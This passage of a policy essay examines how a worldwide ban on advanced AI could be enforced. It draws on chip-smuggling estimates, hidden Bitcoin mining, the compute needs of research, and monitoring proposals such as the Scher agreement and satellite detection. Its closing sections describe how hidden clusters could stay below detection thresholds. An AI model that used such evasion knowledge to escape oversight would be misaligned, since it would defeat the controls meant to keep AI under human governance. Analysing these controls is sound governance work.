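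The two series use different methods. Luxor combines pool data with sales of mining machines and use of its software, according to Particle News' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*. Still, Chinese mining probably rebounded well before 2025. If Cambridge was right about January 2022, the rebound came within months of the ban, and China's share has drifted down since then while its hashrate has roughly tripled. Faster machines account for much of that growth.

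The drop during 2026 may have little to do with the police. According to Hashrate Index, that quarter's map largely shows which miners still had efficient enough hardware and cheap enough power to make a profit.

### Evasion or tolerance

Reasonably modern machines use about 20 joules per trillion hashes. At that rate, 145 EH/s draws about 2.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. It is hard to believe that nobody in authority notices an industry of this size.

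Local officials have reasons not to look for banned Bitcoin mines. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), which summarises the Reuters investigation, places the revival in energy-rich provinces such as Xinjiang. Miners will pay for Xinjiang's spare data-centre space and the electricity it cannot send elsewhere. Canaan, which makes mining machines, also reported fast-growing sales in China, so anyone trying to find the mines could have started with its customers. Neither the Xinjiang government nor the planning agency that issued the ban replied when Reuters asked for comment.

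None of this proves that officials gave permission. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) mentions rumours of police raids in the region that October, so any tolerance may be patchy. Some miners probably hide from officials, while others have their protection. Protected miners would be the harder problem for a world government, because better detectors would expose hidden mines but wouldn't stop a provincial governor from tolerating a mine he already knew about. Soviet geneticists survived in Siberia under the same sort of protection.

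### How many AI chips reached China

The American chip controls differ from the mining ban in that they forbid companies to supply China with advanced chips without a licence but do not make it illegal to use or resell the chips once they are there. Chinese law doesn't either. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in April 2025, when it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited H20 imports itself.

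*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the first careful estimate of the smuggling. Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied 10% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

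The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers the whole period to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measured smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. It estimated the total twice, once from chips diverted out of the legal trade and once from chips resold to buyers. The two estimates should roughly match, because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

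The first estimate starts with the total from every public allegation in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It deducts for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scales the result up for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to handle and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

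| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

The estimates are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. The most important number in Epoch AI's calculation, the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have detected, is also close to a guess. Epoch AI assumes about 25% and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch AI chose its figure partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%.

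Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's total at the median estimate, about a fifth at the low end of the range, and more than half at the high end. These totals leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. Such remote use was generally legal until November 16, 2026, when the US Commerce Department moved to stop it.

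The leak is a much smaller share of the world's stock, roughly 3%. That is still about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

### The prosecutions and Nvidia's admission

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. The larger involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, and two others over a scheme that allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, though other passages suggest prosecutors believe most went there.

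The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors for $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued what Megaspeed had in its data centres and found about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department charged Liaw and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

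The new indictment could also lower the alleged total. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate because the companies' suppliers seemed to be different, but if some of the same servers appear in both, they were counted twice. In the extreme case, where all of Megaspeed's missing chips are already in the Super Micro figure, the total would fall from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to about 170,000. The estimate from the dealers' side would not change.

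Proven cases are much smaller. The case against Hao Global, which ended in a plea deal, involved 1,776 H100s. But cases have become more frequent. An opinion piece on CyberScoop in spring 2026 reported that six men had been charged within three weeks.

For a long time Nvidia denied that there was a problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them. By his account, he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang maintained that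 Nvidia had complied with the export controls, but said it could not control what its customers' customers did (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

That is partly true, but Nvidia also had little reason to look hard, since it had already been paid. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. But an inspector who finds a chip in the right building learns very little about where it will be three months later.

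The American government was also not looking very hard for smugglers. The bureau responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year to enforce them across every kind of restricted technology, while CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. A detection rate of 25% on that budget is weak evidence of what a determined world government could achieve.

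### Prices and supply

If the controls were not working, a chip would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in San Francisco. In September 2024 prices were roughly equal, and the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Through 2025, dealers in China typically charged one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

The gap between Chinese and American prices grew much wider in 2026. Prices are usually compared using a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Dealers told the *Financial Times* that its price in China had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan (about $570,000), according to TechNews' Chinese-language report on black-market prices (June 2026). Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4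 million, five to six times the American price.

Older equipment also became more expensive. By June, servers with A100 chips, a model about five years old, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). A government that stopped chip production would presumably cause similar price increases on a larger scale, and people who might have thrown old chips away would sell them instead.

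These are asking prices, and few servers may have sold at them. Fang (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the $3 million servers, cites dealers in Shenzhen who had run out of B300s and were offering buyers older models. The controls are also only one cause of the high prices. AI chips are scarce everywhere because demand has outgrown what the factories can make (CNAS, 2026). That shortage doesn't explain the difference between Chinese and American prices, but China's own limits on legal imports might explain part of it.

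Rental prices allow a cleaner short-term comparison. After the Commerce Department acted against remote access on November 16, the rent for a B300 in China rose nearly 10% within about three weeks. In the United States, the rent had fallen about 7% since October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour.

The controls have evidently also reduced supply, though nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. Based on Epoch AI's combined figures, China had roughly 8% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which is very little for the second-largest economy. Chinese factories have not made up the shortfall. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter controls, puts production by Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 200,000 a year, against an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. The center also cites the head of the Chinese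 AI company DeepSeek as calling the controls the biggest barrier to progress. By CNAS's count, only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025. The shortage is also driving business to domestic suppliers, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to them.

So the controls have slowed China's acquisition of computing power but have not come close to halting it. Matthew Barnett's assumption that an international ban would make hardware 11 times as expensive now seems less arbitrary. A poorly funded agency has helped to produce about half of that increase in a country whose government wanted the chips. Hardware progress at the rates he used would offset a sixfold price increase in five to eight years.

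High prices keep chips away from most buyers, but they also encourage smuggling, since anyone who gets one B300 server into China can make more than $2 million at the November price.

### How much of this applies to AI research

Cryptocurrency mining is about as easy to hide as large-scale computing can be. Each machine starts earning money soon after it is plugged in and works almost independently of the others. An owner can therefore split a mine among many small sites, and a raid on one of ten equal sites costs only a tenth of the income. The work takes no original thinking, so the owner doesn't need to recruit colleagues and has to trust only an electrician with the secret.

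Training a leading AI system has none of these advantages. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (Peter Barnett, who is a different person from Matthew Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group worried about catastrophic AI.) The chips have to exchange data constantly, and running them takes rare skills. The money comes only at the end, if at all. Even if more than half of China's mining survived, I would expect a far smaller proportion of AI laboratories to survive.

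Running a finished model is much more like mining. Peter Barnett notes that a model that took a huge cluster to train can run on a few chips. Each small group of chips works independently, and its owner can sell the results the same day. If people had copies of a capable model before the ban, the mining figures would be a reasonable guide to how well the authorities could stop them from using it. If the model were good enough to do AI research, it might improve the algorithms without anybody training a large new system.

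Secret AI work would also be harder to count than illegal mining. Outsiders know roughly how much illegal mining goes on because every miner contributes to a public record and most report to a pool, but a hidden laboratory would do neither. Smuggled chips are visible because dealers in China can advertise them. Under a world government, dealers would have to stop advertising, and estimates like Epoch AI's would lose half of their evidence.

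But under a world government, the dealers would also lose their customers. Nearly all of the chips in these cases went to a country where owning them was legal and the authorities welcomed them. American prosecutors can charge a smuggler in New York, but they can't seize a server from a data centre in Shenzhen, as a world government could. Such a government would also control the manufacturer, so it would not have to wait for the company to investigate its own customers, and a buyer who refused an inspection would face worse consequences than losing a supplier. Epoch AI observes that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. At present that mostly improves estimates of smuggling, but police with worldwide jurisdiction could seize the chips.

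Smuggling would still be profitable, and smugglers would still weigh the profit against the risk of being caught and punished. If the government allowed some AI and licensed companies to own chips for it, smugglers could divert chips from the legal trade. If it closed the factories, they could only draw on existing stock. Most of that stock, measured by computing power, is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to find. Chips that have already been smuggled would be harder to find because, as Peter Barnett points out, they may be missing from the records that investigators would use to trace them. He adds that states expecting a ban might build up hidden reserves beforehand.

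Suppose a world government left smugglers no country outside its control, and this cut the share of the world's AI chips lost to smuggling from 3% to 0.3%. With a stock as large as that of late 2025, about 66,000 H100-equivalents would still be lost. That is within Peter Barnett's range for training a leading model, but one group would have to collect most of them to do it. In 2024 a dealer in China told *The New York Times* that companies were ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time.

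## Measurements of what AI research needs

What an underground group could do with a few hundred smuggled chips depends on the work it attempts. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but researchers spend much of their time on small trials, in which they change how a model learns and check whether it learns better.

### The computers behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) tried to find out how small those trials have been. He chose two language models, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and their makers had described them in detail. Barnett went through the reports on these models and three predecessors and listed 36 innovations that the developers had used for pretraining,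 the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them. The most famous is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. They trained every model in the paper on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100.

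About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. About half also used no more computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The hardware figure is less certain than the one for computation. Barnett's data give the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and ten of the other thirteen are among those that used the most computation, at more than 10²² FLOP each. A patient group might still be able to run those experiments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s running efficiently can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At the same speed per chip, eight H100s would take about a year and a half to complete the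 experiments that used the most computation, which trained models to predict several words at once.

Published papers also leave out most failures. A team that reports one successful method may have tried twenty others first, so Barnett's figures understate what researchers used. On the other hand, few of these researchers were short of compute, and people who had to use less could probably have managed, though nobody has measured either effect.

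A bigger worry is that the requirements are rising. Excluding methods that took almost no computation to test, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Of the 22 innovations from before 2023, 15 used 10²¹ FLOP or less, compared with only three of the 14 since then. All three are ways of spreading a large training run across many chips, so they are of little use to somebody who has eight chips. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s. The growth may be happening because the easy ideas are running out, or because researchers are using the bigger computers their employers have bought. His data can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would make progress harder for an underground laboratory.

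### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett counted innovations but did not measure their value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know where this gain had come from.

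Researchers replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer itself, accounted for a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76 and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

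Their explanation is that some methods save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. They define the gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs compute *C*/*f*(*C*) to do as well as the old method does with compute *C*. For most of the components, *f* is roughly the same at every scale, but it grows with *C* for the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

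At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch gave an estimated 352-fold gain, by extrapolation. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they assume from better chips.

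The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the 352 considerably. The study's total of 3,360 is also well short of 22,000. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out later methods that teach models to reason at length. Still, its central finding, that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, comes from direct measurement over the range tested.

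### Finding a method and using it

The two studies are compatible, because Barnett measured the compute that researchers used to develop a method and Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute at which its benefits appear. Researchers developed the Transformer on eight chips, for example, but companies with thousands of chips benefited most from it.

The two studies suggest different forecasts, however. Going by Barnett's study alone, about half of algorithmic research could continue in secret after a government confiscated every large computer, and the dangerous system would take less and less compute to build. Going by the other study, secret research would mostly produce small improvements and would have trouble recognising a big one. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and disappoint in larger ones. For example, an influential 2020 rule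 for dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong partly because it relied on small models, and the correction in 2022 took about 10²³ FLOP of experiments.

The scale at which Gundlach and colleagues find large gains is no longer very large. Eight H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 19 days. A hidden group with that many chips could therefore benefit from the Transformer nearly as much as a typical notable project of 2023 did, and could test new ideas at the same scale. It could run about nineteen such tests a year, while a large company can run hundreds at once. It could not find or exploit methods that help only in much larger runs, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

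Building a leading model would be much harder for such a group than improving the methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an economical model, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million for a Llama model of similar quality. Even the smaller total would take eight chips about forty years. A small group would be more dangerous if it worked out the methods and an official with access to a confiscated data centre put them to use.

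### How fast the requirement falls

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Most published figures are near the bottom of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates of how long the compute needed takes to halve: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 7.5 months from price data.

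The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Peter Barnett and Scher work. For each score on a broad index of tests, the paper tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach it so far. The trends vary between scores, and a subjectively weighted average of them shows the required compute halving every two months.

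The estimates differ partly because the studies measure capability differently. Ho's figure of about 3 is based on how well models predict text after pretraining. Test scores also reflect later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning methods are worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the user then pays more each time the model runs.

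The MIRI figure also measures how cheaply later developers can match a level that others have already reached. These developers know that the level is attainable, can read about the leader's methods, and can often train on a stronger model's answers. An underground group would have some of these advantages if it tried to match today's models, but would lose them if it tried to go further.

Even an annual rate of 3 may be too high, because the models with the newest algorithms also tended to have the most compute, so it is hard to separate their effects. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce Ho's figure of 22,000 about tenfold, which would make the annual rate roughly 2.

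The table shows how long it would take better algorithms to make up for a thousandfold cut in compute at each of these rates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, matching existing test scores | 60-fold | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, predicting text | about 3-fold | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of 2023 models | 2.1-fold | 9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.35-fold | 23 |

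Prices have fallen similarly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with a newer model less than eighteen months later. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about 5-fold a year two years later.

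This is the price of using AI, not the compute needed to create it, and it also reflects cheaper chips and competition among sellers. Other measurements give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices adjusted for quality fell by only about half each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models produce much more text while they reason.

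A ban would end most of this decline, however one measures it. Running the science exam became cheaper because a company trained a new model, and the old model would have stayed expensive. Someone with an illegal copy of a 2026 model would still be running it in 2036 unless somebody had secretly built a better one.

### A legal industry produced these rates

These rates all come from a legal industry whose budgets grew every year, so using any of them to forecast underground research would be a mistake. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of research summaries, reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

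Growing compute budgets may account for part of what looks like invention. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing and keeps training the same kind of Transformer, increasing compute each year as fast as budgets have actually grown. The developer's efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers measuring progress could mistake the growing advantage of one old idea for a steady supply of new ones. If that has happened, a freeze on compute would immediately stop this part of the progress, even if every AI researcher kept working.

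AI researchers also rely on each other's published results. DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that did a great deal with restricted hardware, yet Barnett found that it had invented only 5 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. The other 12 came from elsewhere, mostly through published papers. A hidden laboratory could still use research published before the ban, but it would have little new outside work to draw on afterwards. Funding and staff would presumably shrink too, and Scher expects the reduction to be large.

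Some evidence suggests that cheap research can continue for a long time. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100s, as Barnett's hypothetical group would. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the training time would cost less than $200,000.

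A secret group could easily afford that, though the price would probably rise as the obvious improvements ran out. The contestants also publish their code, so each record builds on the last. And researchers can't use the contest to find methods that only work at scale, or to learn whether its winning tricks help in a model ten thousand times larger. Barnett points out that scarce compute might also push researchers towards methods that suit small computers. Those who remained would then be looking for the kind of progress that a limit on compute does least to prevent.

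### How many people could do it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes estimates of how many people a government might have to watch.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to building leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
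| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 contributors credited in reports on six models and allows for companies that don't publish such lists. The size of the smallest group is partly a matter of opinion. David Luan, who then led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a leading model with a huge computing budget.

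Scher's later paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could meaningfully advance the field. That is few enough for a world government's police to interview all of them every year, and a secret project would struggle to hire fifty of the best-known without somebody noticing that they had gone.

But Luan was describing people who can manage enormous training runs, and a hidden laboratory would not be doing those. It might need a few good researchers with an unusual idea, and they could come from anywhere in the table. Scher and colleagues concede that an attempt to develop a different kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. A list of today's experts would also go out of date. After thirty years, most of them would have retired, and the authorities would have to worry about clever students with old textbooks. By then, far fewer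 people would probably have practical experience, as happened with Soviet genetics after a much shorter ban.

### The models already in circulation

The rates and head counts indicate how quickly a hidden group could make progress, but its starting point matters as much. If a ban began now, the group would start with capable models that people all over the world have already downloaded, whereas in 2012 it would have had very little.

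The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so a copy fits on a portable hard drive. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, had 8 million users in April 2025. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training had already exceeded the limit they propose for new ones. Many of these have open weights. Their draft would only forbid people to modify them with large amounts of further training, and would not try to recall them.

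Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the gap between open and closed models nearly disappeared in 2024 and then reopened in 2025.

These copies let an underground group skip pretraining, the most conspicuous and expensive step. The group could start from a finished model and work on the later stages of training, which have usually taken much less compute, although companies now spend more on them than they used to. It could also train a new model on the finished model's answers. A world government could reasonably hope to keep AI from getting much better than it was when the ban began, but it would have little chance of undoing earlier progress. That may be enough for people who fear superintelligence,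 provided the models in circulation can't help build something more dangerous.

### AI systems that do research

That condition is becoming harder to meet, because AI systems now do some of the research. METR says there are many credible claims that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but that it is hard to tell by how much. Scher expects that by the time any international agreement took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

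A hidden laboratory's scarcest resource would be compute for experiments. An AI system that chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed would in effect double the laboratory's chips. The laboratory would also need fewer employees, so fewer people might inform on it. Tracking human AI researchers would achieve less, because anyone with the system's weights and enough chips could run copies of it.

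Two tests from 2026 found clear limits on what AI can do. In July, METR let AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated in preliminary results that the agents could match at most about $3,000 worth of human effort. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest then available, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An AI researcher with good judgement about small experiments would still need to run large ones, and the chips running it would be unavailable for its experiments.

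The best open models trail the best closed ones, so most underground groups would also have to use weaker models than the leading companies do. But if companies keep releasing better open models, a ban that began a year later would leave those groups with models to copy that are better at research.

Scher points out that the authorities would have one advantage, because people have strong moral and legal objections to constant surveillance of human scientists but far fewer to surveillance of software. Inspectors could read everything that the AI systems in licensed data centres produce and look for forbidden research. They could not do this for a copy of a system on a private computer, or easily for one that belonged to their superiors. Officials who had confiscated the companies' best models and the data centres to run them could do AI research on a large scale with hardly any human researchers.

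## Engineering estimates of how much hidden computing could be found

A world government could put an inspector in every licensed data centre and still miss chips hidden in a building it didn't know about. How many chips a group could hide, and what it could do with them, are partly engineering questions, and several teams have worked on them since 2025. Their work was meant for treaties between rival states, but it is also relevant to a world government because chips would need the same electricity and cooling.

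### The chip rules in the Scher agreement

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft agreement for a worldwide halt in November 2025. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors their code and data, use only approved methods and wait for written permission. Smaller training runs would need no permission. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

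To stop people from breaking these limits in private, the agreement would forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Very few individuals own more than 16, so hardly anybody would have to give up a personal machine. An unmonitored building could legally hold two standard eight-chip servers, but not a third.

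The number 16 makes more sense alongside the training limits. The time a training run takes is

*t* = *C* ÷ (*n* × *s* × *u*),

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the top speed of each chip and *u* is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about 18 days for 10²² FLOP and five years for 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues' own figures, about a week and two years, are lower because they assume 50% of top speed and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. Either way, a group that kept within the chip limit could soon reach the level at which monitoring starts, but it would need years to reach the forbidden level.

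The group could break another rule much sooner. The agreement allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training for models that already exist. Sixteen chips could reach that limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. The group could start from one of the downloaded models that already exceed the ceiling for new ones. The paper describes all its numbers as guesses and says the chip limit might have to come down to eight.

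### Monitoring, tracking and finding

Any such limit has to keep working as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable as the threshold falls, but not the search for hidden chips. They also compared eight proposals for controlling AI and found that most attention had gone to chips already under monitoring.

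Once a chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can watch it through cameras, measure its electricity use and data traffic, and repeat some of the calculations its owner has declared. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power. This works about as well for small jobs as for large ones, because the inspectors monitor every chip. It gets more expensive as the threshold falls, since more people have the means to break the rules.

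Monitoring becomes much harder if existing models are dangerous to run, because checking that nobody is training a new model is easier than judging what an existing one is being used for. Scher and colleagues thought when they wrote their draft that just running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption is less safe now that AI systems do some AI research.

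New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the processors to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. If tracking failed, a government could close a few factories. Rebels could not easily replace them because, as Peter Barnett points out, new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

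A falling threshold helps thieves a little, because they need to steal fewer chips. It might eventually make a secret chip factory worthwhile too, since simpler chips would be enough. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

Some proposals would build the monitoring into the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters of how much computing a chip has done, are the least developed. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and about four more years to get them into wide use. By then, more companies may be able to make advanced chips. A world government could avoid this problem by keeping chip factories closed until the new designs were ready.

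### What satellites can see

Satellites reliably reveal AI data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That much power can run roughly 10,000 H100s, about 600 times the number the Scher agreement would allow outside monitored sites.

Large data centres are conspicuous mainly because of their cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists backup generators and an electrical substation among the features its researchers look for. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and an entire installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

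The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four buildings are very little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone tried hard to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

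The table combines the satellite limits with the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose for registering clusters. It assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Visible to satellites? | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | Yes | Day 1 |
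| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | Doubtful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 10 months | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | No | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1 kilowatt | 80 years | No | Never |

The timetable looks optimistic in the lower rows. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their agreement also gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but their plan expects the smallest ones to take two years.

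A hidden cluster just too small for satellites to detect could reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within three days. In a hundred days, it could train a model with more than ten times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Satellites alone would therefore do little to enforce the limit.

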